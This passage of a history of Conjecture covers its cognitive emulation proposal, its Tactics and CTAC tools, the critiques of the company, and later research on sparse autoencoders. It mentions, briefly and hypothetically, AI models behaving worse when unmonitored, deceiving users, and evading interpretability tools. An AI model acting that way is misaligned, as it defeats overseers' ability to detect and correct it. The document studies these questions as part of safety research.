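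### Competing with deep learning

One commenter thought a CoEm would be harder to build than an ordinary AGI. He said researchers had tried for decades to assemble intelligence from parts they understood, with poor results until they switched to what Conjecture calls Magic. Some people were still trying, but he had seen nothing from them that came close to deep learning.

Conjecture had an advantage over those researchers because it could use language models as components. Older systems often failed because somebody had to write down every bit of common sense in advance. A modern programmer can use a language model to judge whether an email sounds angry and write ordinary code for everything else. In its July introduction, Conjecture planned to train language models for specific, predictable tasks and to use them sparingly. That is a reasonable answer to the historical objection, but using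 the model more sparingly should also make the system less capable, because the hybrid succeeds where the old systems failed thanks to the Magic in the language model.

In its original post, Conjecture called cognitive emulation a slower path to AGI, which raises the question of what happens while everybody else takes the fast one. One reader asked whether the plan depended on lawmakers banning the competing approach. Another liked the idea but expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and he thought mainstream AI would become catastrophically dangerous within about five. He also suspected that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and criticised Conjecture for not mentioning any plan to gain time. His estimate may be too high, because he was thinking of copying the brain's circuits, which Conjecture had explicitly ruled out, but the question of timing doesn't depend on his estimate.

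By December 2024, the company's answer was to assume that society would choose not to go straight for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Leahy and Alfour state this assumption in their roadmap and refer readers to a separate document, *A Narrow Path*, for the policies that would achieve it. The assumption makes the plan consistent, but CoEm could not end the dangerous period by itself. Other people would first have to slow down the race, and CoEm would then offer something safer to build in the meantime. One reader thought the idea would be easy to put into law, since a legislator could require that an AI do nothing you couldn't pay an employee to do.

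### Are humans a good model?

Critics also asked why anyone would want to copy humans, who are hard to interpret, often refuse to change their minds and fall for manipulation. One commenter objected sharply to Conjecture's statement that we know how to build safe systems out of people. He pointed to corporations whose leaders were racing to build AI, and noted that Conjecture gave this race as its reason for keeping the technical details secret. Another reader answered that food and medicine are much safer than they were in Victorian times, so institutions seem to learn, though slowly.

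Conjecture's position is easier to defend if cognitive emulation is compared with other AI rather than with an ideal. The company claims only that people have learned where human thinking works acceptably and where the damage it does is limited. Nobody has comparable experience with large neural networks. A reader with a background in neuroscience added that software would be easier to control than a person, even if its mind were equally complicated. Engineers can stop it, inspect and edit every connection, restore an earlier state, and run it through the same situation thousands of times.

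Conjecture didn't say which features of human thinking a CoEm must have for human experience to apply, so nobody can check whether a given system qualifies. The company wanted to build systems that are safe for the same reasons as humans, which requires knowing those reasons. Some may lie in the emotions and values that it planned to leave out. Others may be that people are physically weak, live among others and need sleep.

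### What Conjecture kept secret

Much of this uncertainty was deliberate. Conjecture said in the post that it would share few technical details because most other developers were racing towards AI that was as powerful and general as possible. The post had also been reviewed under the company's infohazard policy.

One reader was confused by this and asked why a company would hide methods for controlling AI. The secrecy makes more sense if the methods also make AI more capable, because a good way of combining language models into reliable larger systems would help a competitor who had no interest in limiting them. But the secrecy also kept outsiders from judging whether the plan was feasible. Several readers asked for one concrete line of research. Another called the post a wish rather than a research agenda, and said that if "make non-magical, humanlike systems" were something you could just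 do, there would hardly be an alignment problem. LessWrong also lists a post by two readers devoted to questions about the proposal.

Some readers were more positive, and liked that the proposal was really different from other approaches and at least looked like a plan. But the secrecy also meant that other researchers had little to build on. One wrote that his expectations for Conjecture had dropped sharply, because a small organisation is most useful when it produces parts that others can adopt, as its interpretability work had done. He thought CoEm would matter only if the company succeeded on its own.

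### From safety proposal to programming tools

Conjecture already aimed its July introduction partly at customers, presenting CoEm as a way to automate business processes with AI whose steps users could read, edit and correct. The company also called CoEm the only architecture it knew of that both limits a system's abilities and makes the system reason in ways people can follow, but it published no experiment with this claim.

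The December 2024 roadmap is much more detailed. Leahy and Alfour now spoke of "cognitive software", meaning programs for tasks that you could describe on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. They compared developing AI to maintaining a notorious database program, which its engineers reportedly understood so poorly that they ran millions of tests after every change. They considered AI worse, because engineers can at least test parts of the database separately.

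They divided the work into five phases and put cognitive emulation last, although they said that Conjecture was working on several phases at once.

| Phase | Aim | State in December 2024, according to Leahy and Alfour |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A platform for writing and running programs that use language models | Tactics, open for an alpha test |
| Programming language | A language with model calls built in | CTAC, available as an early proof of concept |
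| Horizontal scaling | Combining many simple programs without losing oversight | Some internal debugging tools, not ready for wide release |
| Vertical scaling | Teaching a model new things and predicting how it will generalise | Significant progress claimed in highly speculative internal research |
| Cognitive emulation | Programs that reason as people do | A fair amount of work claimed, details left for later |

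Tactics was an online platform that handled databases, logins and servers. A short program on it could send a request to a language model and store the answer. In the roadmap's example, a single line requests a random fluffy mammal. CTAC, the language for these programs, borrowed ideas from Ltac, a language for guiding a computer through mathematical proofs. Ltac has a command that tries a step and restores the proof's earlier state if the step fails. Leahy and Alfour wanted similar commands for AI, including one that would make a system review and comment on its recent steps. They described CTAC as very far from complete.

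Tactics put only part of the original proposal into practice. As the line about the fluffy mammal shows, anyone reading the program can see exactly where it calls a language model, much as a Rust programmer can see the word "unsafe". This made Magic easier to track but didn't reduce it, because the model behind the call was as opaque as before. Users could switch between model providers, so the components could be the same large, general models that the July introduction had presented as the risky default. As Leahy and Alfour describe the platform, nothing in it kept a program within human abilities.

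For the third phase, Leahy and Alfour took inspiration from Voyager, a system by other researchers in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs for particular tasks instead of controlling the game directly. Later programs can reuse earlier ones, so the system gains skill by accumulating code that people can read, while the network stays unchanged. A person could review the code before it runs, pause it while it runs, or study the record afterwards.

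Leahy and Alfour also describe what went wrong with Voyager. It wrote sensible programs for making a chest and mining coal, but later ones were much narrower, such as one for catching five fish safely and a second version of one for mining five pieces of coal. A library that grows like this soon becomes too messy for anyone to oversee, even though every program in it is readable. They saw this as the main problem of the third phase and proposed better debugging tools and measures of complexity, but reported no solution.

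The fourth phase comes closest to the questions Conjecture asked in its interpretability period. Leahy and Alfour imagined an "empty" language model that first learns general patterns but no facts. Engineers would then add facts one at a time and check what the model concluded from each, so they would know both what had gone into the model and what it had learned. Training such a model cost more than Conjecture could afford, so the company worked instead on fine-tuning existing models, aiming to predict what a model would learn from a given set of facts or instructions. Leahy and Alfour wrote that they thought they knew "how to get all the way", but they gave no measurements that would let a reader judge this.

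### What the company demonstrated

In the two weeks after the roadmap, Conjecture published instructions for using Tactics to build a text-based game and a copy of the browser game *Infinite Craft*, in which players combine words to create new ones. These examples show that Tactics could run simple applications, but they have little to do with whether an AI can reason like a person or stay within limits that its engineers predicted.

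Conjecture could have tested on a small scale whether a bounded, human-like system is possible. It could have chosen an office task, published a list of things its system would be unable to do, and invited outsiders to make the system do them. It could also have replaced some of the people in a real workflow with the system and compared the errors before and after. The company doesn't seem to have published either kind of test, or a comparison between a CoEm and an ordinary language model on the same task. Unpublished results may exist, since the company has a secrecy policy. But the public record contains a proposal, a design outline, a roadmap and an early programming platform, none of which shows whether such a system is possible.

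Leahy, who had led Conjecture since its founding, announced in a March 2026 retrospective that the company was coming to an end. He moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. He is its US executive director, according to Democracy Now!'s *Connor Leahy*. The roadmap had assumed that the world would decide not to build superintelligence first, and his new job concerns that decision.

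## Why Conjecture changed course

When Conjecture announced cognitive emulation as its new primary safety proposal in February 2023, it didn't explain why it preferred this to interpretability. Leahy later published arguments against relying on interpretability, but he didn't connect them to the company's decision. Sharkey's later review of the sparse autoencoder report covers that project's mistakes but not the change of direction.

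We therefore have to piece the reasons together from statements that Conjecture's staff made for other purposes. At various times they said that their research hadn't given anyone new abilities, that extracting features from large models might cost too much, that money and time were short, and that interpretability might help AI companies more than it helped safety. We are inferring that these considerations led to the decision, and some of them became public only afterwards.

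### A test that polytopes failed

In the November 2022 retrospective, Leahy and colleagues wrote that most of the company's work had made no meaningful progress on alignment, and that none of its research had revealed new ways to make neural networks more interpretable. They thought the clearest sign of progress in interpretability was a new "affordance", something concrete that a discovery lets people do for the first time. A way to remove one false belief from a language model without disturbing its other beliefs would count. The polytope team had found a new way to describe networks, but it was unclear how anyone could use it to interpret one. Leahy and colleagues thought it might still bring useful methods closer.

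Conjecture judged its other work just as harshly as its interpretability research. The *Simulators* essay had taken months, and experienced researchers didn't find it helpful. The posts on epistemology mostly pointed at the hard part of the problem without solving any of it, and the Refine incubator hadn't produced radically new research agendas.

Eight months is a short time to expect a breakthrough. Alex Flint commented that alignment research has historically been slow, and that people who made real progress seem to have spent a long time thinking about the problem. Flint also asked how Conjecture chose what to work on in each of its two-week research sprints.

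The verdict also soon became outdated. The December sparse autoencoders had worked convincingly only on artificial data, but they were simple enough for others to use and much closer to an affordance than anything in the polytope paper. Leahy and colleagues had seen signs of this in November, when they reported that the interpretability team had learned more in the past two months than in the six before that.

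The test explains why Conjecture gave up on polytopes, but not why it turned away from interpretability. Cognitive emulation would have failed the same test in February 2023, because Conjecture had not shown anything people could do with it.

### The cost of taking trained networks apart

Conjecture had said in its December report that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training them. If so, the team's research might never help anyone interpret the most capable systems, where safety researchers need that help most.

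Networks without superposition, the alternative that attracted the team, come closest to linking the two research programmes. But such a network could still be a single large model with whatever abilities its training happened to produce, which is what Conjecture wanted to avoid in a CoEm. The February proposal doesn't mention the resources needed to extract features, so it is a guess that Leahy and Alfour had them in mind.

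The estimate was also weak, and the team's experiments in January and February 2023 pointed to far fewer features per neuron. The team may therefore have had reason to doubt the estimate before Conjecture announced its new direction.

Even a correct cost estimate wouldn't settle whether inspection is worthwhile. Suppose inspecting a model costs as much as training it. A developer could then spend only half of a fixed budget on training. That would be a large sacrifice for a company in a race, but well worth making if the inspection prevented a catastrophe. Cognitive emulation would require a similar sacrifice, since Conjecture itself expected it to be a slower path to AGI.

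### Money for one agenda

In November 2022, Leahy and colleagues still believed that alignment research needed a large portfolio of bets, but because funding was limited, they decided to concentrate on a "unifying agenda" for the time being. They also regretted spending a few months making their work easier for funders to follow, which had slowed the research down.

The shortage is plausible because Conjecture raised about 10 million dollars in 2022 and had at least 22 employees by mid-2023. That is roughly 450,000 dollars per employee for salaries, computing and everything else, which might last two or three years without further income.

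The agenda that Leahy and colleagues described in November combined mechanistic interpretability, the study of language models, epistemology and research tools. A shortage of money explains why a company would narrow its research, but not why Conjecture chose cognitive emulation. It may have done so partly because cognitive emulation was easier to sell. A business seems more likely to pay for software that automates a task in steps its staff can check than for a list of a small model's features. By July 2023, Conjecture was offering software of roughly that kind.

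This is an inference, and the retrospective gives some reason to doubt it. Leahy and colleagues still intended to keep the product work from disrupting the research, and they promised not to build models beyond the state of the art for their products.

Ben Pace, who had advised Conjecture's staff when they visited his offices, commented that selling products might be the beginning of the end. He guessed that Conjecture could need three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable, and that it would lose its focus on alignment in the meantime. He also worried that a successful product would draw more people and money into AI. But he admitted he didn't know what he would do if wealthy donors refused to pay.

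Concentrating on a single agenda can also hurt other researchers. The reader who thought small organisations add most through work others can adopt gave Conjecture's interpretability research and *Simulators* as examples. Two other readers saw some merit in the change. One argued that researchers tend to neglect ideas that will probably fail but would matter enormously if they worked. The other thought understanding existing networks was somewhat more promising than cognitive emulation, but that so many people were already working on it that somebody should perhaps try something else.

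That last argument fits this case badly, though it is reasonable in general. Conjecture's small team had just published a method that larger laboratories soon used as well, so it could evidently contribute to a field that others were working in.

### Too little time

Conjecture believed it was working against a deadline. In November, Leahy and colleagues wrote that they had to advance much faster than traditional science to solve alignment in time. In the February proposal, Conjecture called it "intrinsically dangerous" to develop AI the usual way, making it as general and powerful as possible, as quickly as possible. On its website, Conjecture wrote that developers might deploy transformative AI within the next decade, and that nobody yet knew how to make it safe.

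In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), Leahy guessed that if all the greatest physicists dropped string theory and studied neural networks instead, they would understand the networks in about ten years. But he expected that within a couple of years, AI agents would either become powerful enough to kill everyone or come under some form of control. By those estimates, an effort to understand networks after training would finish years too late.

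Leahy also gave a reason to think that a system's design could make it understandable. Scientists have to teach their methods to others and let them check the results, which they do mainly through language. Language can convey only a little of what goes on in a brain, so the steps people share have to be fairly simple. Leahy took human science as proof that a system can achieve as much as science has without leaps of logic that nobody can explain. He expected neural networks to learn such leaps unless their design prevented it.

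The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, objected that scientists often follow hunches they can't explain, and only make their reasoning clear when they defend the result. Leahy largely agreed. He said it might take 50 years of research to reproduce intuitive thinking cleanly, but that language models capture most of what's needed from it.

This is a large concession, because the language model would be as opaque as before, and understanding such models is the job Leahy had given the physicists ten years to do. Conjecture could reply that a small component with a narrow job is less dangerous than a large model in charge of everything. That is plausible, but the safety would then come from limiting the component rather than from understanding it.

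Time pressure also counts against cognitive emulation itself. One reader thought that anyone building a competitive AGI from scratch should have started about seven years earlier. Another replied that the first project to sequence the human genome took ten years, and a competitor that started about seven years later with a different technology finished at about the same time. This comparison would help Conjecture only if its method were faster, but Conjecture expected it to be slower.

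The interview appeared four months after the announcement. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, and people were using a program called AutoGPT to turn it into an agent that pursues goals by itself. Leahy's sense of urgency may have grown since February, so his numbers are only indirect evidence of what he thought then.

### Leahy's case against relying on interpretability

Leahy criticised the field most directly in a talk at MIT in March 2023. He summarised his two main arguments that August in *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* (Leahy, 2023).

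The technical argument is that the model is only part of an AI system. Leahy expects an AGI to learn as it goes and to move much of its thinking into its surroundings, so predicting its behaviour would also require modelling those surroundings. He also expects it to reason about its own thinking, so researchers would need a theory of how it thinks and learns.

AutoGPT is a simple example. As Leahy described it in the Clearer Thinking interview, the program asks GPT-4 for a plan, carries out GPT-4's commands, such as web searches, and feeds back the results. When he asked for an impressive piece of science, the system searched online, settled on a class of compounds that might help to treat cancer, and saved this conclusion in its long-term memory. GPT-4's weights didn't change, so even a perfect description of them wouldn't have revealed that the system was looking into those compounds. That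 information was in the memory and the search results.

One reader doubted that an AGI would work this way. He argued that storing thoughts outside the model is slow and that it would be more efficient for the system to modify itself. Leahy strongly disagreed but called this a crux and said he might be wrong about it. The objection doesn't help the case for interpretability, since any description of a system's weights would soon be out of date if the system kept rewriting itself. Another reader said that a language model's environment is simply text, which researchers have. Leahy answered that he was mainly talking about more general systems.

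The argument shows that interpretability is not enough on its own, but it could still be useful. If researchers could tell from a model's activations that it was deceiving its user, they could act on this without having to simulate the outside world. The argument also applies to a CoEm, because its behaviour would depend on the tools and documents it worked with. Conjecture's later rules against autonomous agents and in favour of human involvement would reduce this problem, though the company could apply similar rules to an ordinary language model.

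Another forum writer took a similar argument further, suggesting that an agent and its environment may form a system so complex that the quickest way to predict its behaviour is to run it. Studying the model's internals in fine detail would then be no more reliable than testing it. But the writer thought rougher approximations of the system had a realistic chance of predicting its behaviour well, which leaves room for interpretability with more modest aims.

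Leahy's other argument is political. In *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, he predicts that most interpretability research will make AI more capable rather than improve oversight, because institutions have little incentive to give up capability gains or accept monitoring. For example, if researchers discover that a tenth of a network does nothing, its developer can remove that part and save money. But if they discover that the model behaves worse when nobody is monitoring it, the developer may have to delay a product to act on the finding, and often nobody can force the developer to do so.

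The written summary gives no example of a capability gain from interpretability, so it doesn't show how large the effect might be. Leahy called the work of Chris Olah's team brilliant but extremely early, and thought that at the time it did more to make companies like Anthropic look safe than to reduce the danger. He added that much of his opinion came from the lack of coordination between developers and the drawbacks of publishing research that competitors could read.

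With these qualifications, the argument is mainly against publishing interpretability research during a race. One reader proposed sharing results only within a screened network of safety groups, but conceded that its members might move to companies focused on capabilities. Conjecture was better placed than most to try this because its secrecy policy already had a category for work that staff could share with selected outsiders.

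That policy also shows that Conjecture already knew of the danger. It had been releasing its interpretability work under the policy since July 2022, and in November Leahy and colleagues encouraged other organisations to publish more short experiments. In the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*, Leahy encouraged young researchers to work on the "massive orchard" of easy problems in interpretability and AI safety. He must have come to weigh the risk differently at some point, but the talk took place a month after the cognitive emulation post, so it can't show that he did so before the decision.

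Leahy noted that several other people were developing similar doubts about interpretability, and one more expressed them in the comments. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda now thinks that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead, and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Nanda's view supports Leahy's pessimism about completely understanding trained networks, but not his claim about capabilities, and it doesn't make cognitive emulation any more likely to work.

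### When interpretability lost its place

Interpretability was still part of Conjecture's plan in November 2022. Leahy and colleagues were drafting a post on how it would fit with the company's other research, and they were hiring research engineers. Over the next three months, the interpretability team published the sparse autoencoder report and two studies of the numbers inside language models, and began a second round of autoencoder experiments. The later study came out on 21 February 2023, four days before the cognitive emulation post. Conjecture was evidently still doing interpretability research when it turned to cognitive emulation.

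In the proposal, Conjecture wrote that researchers could gain a massive amount of insight into alignment from current systems, and that they should exhaust that insight before anyone pushed the frontier further. This reads almost like a defence of interpretability, but the company's main goal had changed. Leahy and Alfour's much bleaker view of reverse-engineering trained models dates from the roadmap of December 2024.

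One outside account dates the new direction to November 2022, and Leahy traced its first rough ideas to that summer. If either is right, the founders were developing cognitive emulation while the interpretability team was producing its most successful result.

Many of the interpretability researchers left after the announcement. The change of plan may have led them to leave, and their departure also made their research harder to continue. The dates alone don't show how much of the decline in interpretability research was the founders' choice.

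### The anonymous critique of June 2023

On 12 June 2023, two anonymous writers published a long critique of Conjecture on LessWrong and on the forum of the effective altruism movement, from which the company recruited many of its staff. One was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years of experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the community.

They thought most of Conjecture's public research was low quality. In their view, the researchers often left their assumptions unclear, chose favourable examples and reported isolated observations without testing whether they held elsewhere. They doubted that all of this research combined would make an acceptable workshop paper, which is held to a lower standard than a conference paper. They also thought that the leaders had little research experience and had hired too many people before finding a promising direction.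 They expected Conjecture to want more major changes of course and thought its size would make these harder.

The critics attributed more of the company's development to money than Conjecture did. They wrote that Conjecture had wanted to become an alignment research organisation funded by investors connected with effective altruism, and that it turned more towards venture capital when it largely failed to raise that money. They estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products, which by then included a transcription tool called Verbalize. They feared that investors with little interest in alignment would push the company to put profit first.

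The regrets about products and venture capital in the November retrospective support part of this account. But the critics described investor pressure as a future danger and did not claim that investors had asked for cognitive emulation.

Outsiders can't verify another of the critics' claims, that Conjecture presented itself as more focused on products to investors than to alignment funders. The critics cited sources they couldn't name. A commenter who had spoken to current and former staff had heard that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce catastrophic risks.

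Conjecture called the critique a hit piece. It said the critique contained inaccuracies, criticized outdated strategies, and referred to private conversations too vaguely for Conjecture to respond. It also claimed that most of the content came from confidential discussions with funders in August 2022. The critics denied this and said that more than 90 percent came from public information and their own impressions.

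Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak, as it had already written in November. It complained that the critics hadn't engaged with its current direction, but its reply didn't explain that direction or the reasons for it. Instead, it wrote that anyone who cared about slowing the AI race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence.

The most detailed defence came from a commenter who had his own doubts about cognitive emulation. He argued that Conjecture was looking for a rare large success, so most of its attempts would fail even if its approach was sound. He thought it made more sense to ask how the company responded to failure, and that short projects with quick reports were a reasonable response. He also knew several independent researchers who had changed direction because of the posts on SVD and sparse autoencoders. Another commenter asked how funders could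 choose between such companies if they couldn't judge them by their results. The critics added that the cost of the failures should count as well as the successes.

A researcher who knew some of the founders from EleutherAI was not convinced by the criticism of Leahy's character but shared some of the frustration with the research. The researcher thought only a few posts, such as those on polytopes and on how AI might evade interpretability tools, were as good and original as expected.

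The critics based much of their verdict on the polytope work, the *Simulators* essay and the secrecy policy, which Conjecture's leaders had been excited about in the third quarter of 2022. They mentioned the sparse autoencoder report but assessed it only after the commenter brought it up. They then largely agreed that it was valuable, though less influential than the best work elsewhere. Leahy and colleagues had written their own verdict on interpretability a month before that report came out, so both verdicts were based mainly on the polytope work.

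## What became of sparse autoencoders

The founders' retrospective and the anonymous critique were both written before other researchers took sparse autoencoders (SAEs) further. Conjecture had shown that the method worked on artificial data, but not whether it would work on language models. In the autumn of 2023, two teams got much better results on real models. Within another year the largest AI companies were training SAEs on their own systems, and the most serious doubts about the method came after that.

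### From the replications to real language models

*[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, the June 2023 post with public code, mentions two further replications, by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. The result on artificial data was therefore well established within six months.

The June replicators wanted to try larger models next, and to use automated scoring to test whether the learned directions were easier to interpret than neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues did both in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, supervised the project. The team studied the residual streams of two Pythia models, with 512 and 1,024 dimensions. It used the same matrix for encoding and decoding and didn't divide the penalty by the size of the dictionary.

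To score a feature, the team gave GPT-4 five passages that strongly activated it and asked for a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each token in ten other passages, five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, so a perfect description would get 1. Some scores were low. In one dictionary, a feature for the letter W scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

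On average, the SAE features still scored far higher than the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components or directions from independent component analysis, an older method that looks for signals whose distributions are far from a bell curve. But the advantage shrank with depth. Independent component analysis did about as well in layer 4 of the smaller model, and in the last layer the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives. Dictionaries with fewer elements than the residual stream has dimensions also scored about as well as larger ones, so high scores don't show that an SAE has separated features in superposition.

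In a second test, Cunningham and colleagues studied how the features affect the model's predictions. They had the model complete sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They also ran it on a version with "Vanessa" instead of "Bob", copied some of the feature coefficients from that run into the original one, and measured how close the predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence. They had to copy fewer SAE features than principal components to get equally close. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the penalty seems to have mattered.

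The dictionaries missed a lot of the information in the activations. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of the smaller model with the SAE's reconstruction, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 25 to 40. In dictionaries trained on MLP neurons, which Conjecture had studied, many elements stopped activating, sometimes leaving fewer live elements than neurons. As the team varied the sparsity penalty, sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly, without the bend one might expect at the correct setting. The team took this as some evidence that no single correct dictionary exists.

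### Anthropic's one-layer model

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 4 October 2023) reported a more thorough study of a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The Anthropic team trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 elements, or 1 to 256 times the number of neurons. Most of the detailed analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 elements.

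Bricken and colleagues used nearly the same method as Conjecture, but they subtracted a bias from each activation before encoding and added it back afterwards. They also periodically reset dead elements to respond to activations the SAE was rebuilding badly. They found that more training data made the features sharper and easier to interpret, which fits Sharkey's suspicion that Conjecture had trained its autoencoders too little. They also looked for a simple number for judging whether an SAE was working, as Conjecture had with its three signs, but found nothing satisfactory.

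They had also tried older dictionary learning methods. They preferred the SAE partly because it could handle very large datasets and partly because it was less powerful. A more powerful algorithm might find features in the activations that the model cannot access. An SAE is less likely to do this because it is built much like an MLP layer.

Anthropic also tested the alternative that Conjecture's team had found increasingly attractive, which was to build models without superposition. It trained models whose neurons were so sparse that superposition was impossible, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose there are four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for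 A, the model is certain about A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is

3/4 · ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens, and its loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Training favours the neuron with two meanings because it gives the lower loss. The Anthropic team concluded that changes to a language model's architecture can't make all its neurons monosemantic. This is a serious problem for the fallback in Conjecture's report, but less so for cognitive emulation, which was supposed to be understandable at the level of larger components.

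### Who was first

Sparse coding, the underlying mathematics, is older than both Conjecture and Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues note that Yun and colleagues applied it to the residual stream of a language model in 2021. *Toy Models of Superposition*, the Anthropic paper Conjecture was responding to, had also listed dictionary learning as one of Anthropic's strategies against superposition.

Conjecture published its results on artificial data, and a first attempt on a language model, about ten months before Anthropic's paper. But Anthropic had started its work independently, as Tristan Hume's comment on the report shows.

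The two efforts were connected, however. Conjecture thanks Bricken for comments on the report, which also cites earlier work by him and colleagues on autoencoders that remove noise. Bricken later replicated the report's result and became the first author of Anthropic's paper.

Each side credits the other. Bricken and colleagues call their method "similar to Sharkey, et al." and mention interim reports that investigated the approach independently. Sharkey describes their paper and the one he supervised as parallel works that used the method identified in his post. When a reader praised the post but got the order of the papers wrong, Sharkey pointed out that neither the post nor the paper he supervised could be a reproduction of Anthropic's results. Nobody seems to dispute that Conjecture published first, though Anthropic would probably have developed the method anyway.

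Sharkey's estimate that the report sped up progress by between 0.1 and 4 months is consistent with this. The estimate can't be checked, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the report. At the upper figure, Anthropic would have published in February 2024 instead of October 2023, and the lower figure is about three days. Sharkey was well placed to guess because he knew many of the people involved, but he was assessing his own work and doesn't explain how he arrived at the range. It is still a modest claim for a post that made him well known. Filan (2025), in *41*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety, introduced him as best known for his early work on SAEs.

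The influence on Cunningham and colleagues is easier to establish, since they write that Conjecture's report motivated their work.

### Large models and the cost of reading them

Researchers scaled the method up quickly in 2024. Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4. In April, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs and study their basic properties. That summer the team released *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The SAEs have over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap.

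These projects help check Conjecture's fear that extracting features from the largest models might take more compute than training them. Cunningham and colleagues needed less than an hour on a single graphics processor for each SAE, and described the compute required as orders of magnitude less than that used to train the model. Gemma Scope needed much more. Google DeepMind (2024) put the total at about 15 percent of the compute used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, not counting the compute used to prepare that model's training labels. The project also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly a million times the size of English Wikipedia.

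That 15 percent covers SAEs for every layer and sublayer of two models and for selected layers of a third. So the fear was wrong for models and dictionaries of this size, although part of the reasoning behind it was right. The SAEs do have hundreds of billions of parameters, several times as many as the three models together. Training them was still feasible because each used only 4 to 16 billion tokens, while models like Gemma 2 are trained on trillions. Conjecture's estimate had left out the amount of training data, which turned out to be the deciding factor.

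But Conjecture was asking how much compute it would take to extract all of a model's features, and nobody knows whether Gemma Scope's dictionaries come close to capturing them all. Repeating the analysis ten times during training at the same scale would also take one and a half times as much compute as the training itself. Compute is still a practical concern for methods that cover several layers at once. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes code that skips inactive elements, so that the computation grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

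In May 2024, the post *EIS XIII* argued that Anthropic's work with large models consisted of illustrative examples and cherry-picked demonstrations, and that nobody had yet shown SAEs to be competitive for finding and fixing faults in a model. Researchers spent much of the next two years testing whether SAEs were competitive at this.

### Readable features in random networks

The automated scores were the main evidence that SAEs worked on real models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these scores on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They trained SAEs on the activations, then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and use each description to judge where in a text the feature was active.

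In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the team gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. In small models, trained and random networks differed more clearly, consistent with an earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues on their one-layer transformer.

A random network can produce readable features because its input is already structured. For example, the word "serendipitous" is rare and has a clear meaning, and a random network still maps it to recognisable activations. An SAE can then find a feature for that word even though the network is untrained. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random networks increase the sparsity of their input, but leave the question open.

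Features in the trained models did differ in one respect, responding to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if they became more abstract. In the random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This suggests that SAEs pick up something the model has learned and that the usual scores miss it. The result also weakens the evidence from Conjecture's second round of experiments, where many of the readable features in a tiny model concerned single tokens or punctuation. Without a random network for comparison, we can't tell how many of those features came from training.

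### A harder version of Conjecture's test

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues went back to artificial data and measured recovery with the same cosine similarity measure as Conjecture. They thought a ratio of about two features per dimension had made the problem too easy, so they used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time.

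This is much more crowded than Conjecture's data. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by 0.1, so 20 active features together produce a false reading of about 0.1 · √20, or 0.45, for an absent feature. That is almost half the typical strength of a feature that is present, compared with about a sixth in Conjecture's data.

The team gave four modern SAE designs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth, called TopK because it keeps only the K highest coefficients, recovered 99.9 percent. The activations therefore held enough information to recover the features, but the other three designs learned wrong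 dictionaries that still reconstructed the activations fairly well. Conjecture's researchers had worried about this kind of failure before their own test went so well.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, as they probably are in language models. The rarest appeared about once in 300,000 activations. All four designs now explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones. Missing such a rare feature adds practically nothing to the loss, so training does little to make an autoencoder find it. This is bad for safety because a model's most dangerous behaviour may well be rare. It also means the costs reported so far may cover finding only the common features.

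The test didn't include the original design with an L1 penalty, so we don't know how Conjecture's own autoencoder would have done.

The team found that, on real models, SAEs with part of the network fixed at random values scored nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on the standard tests.

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
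| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

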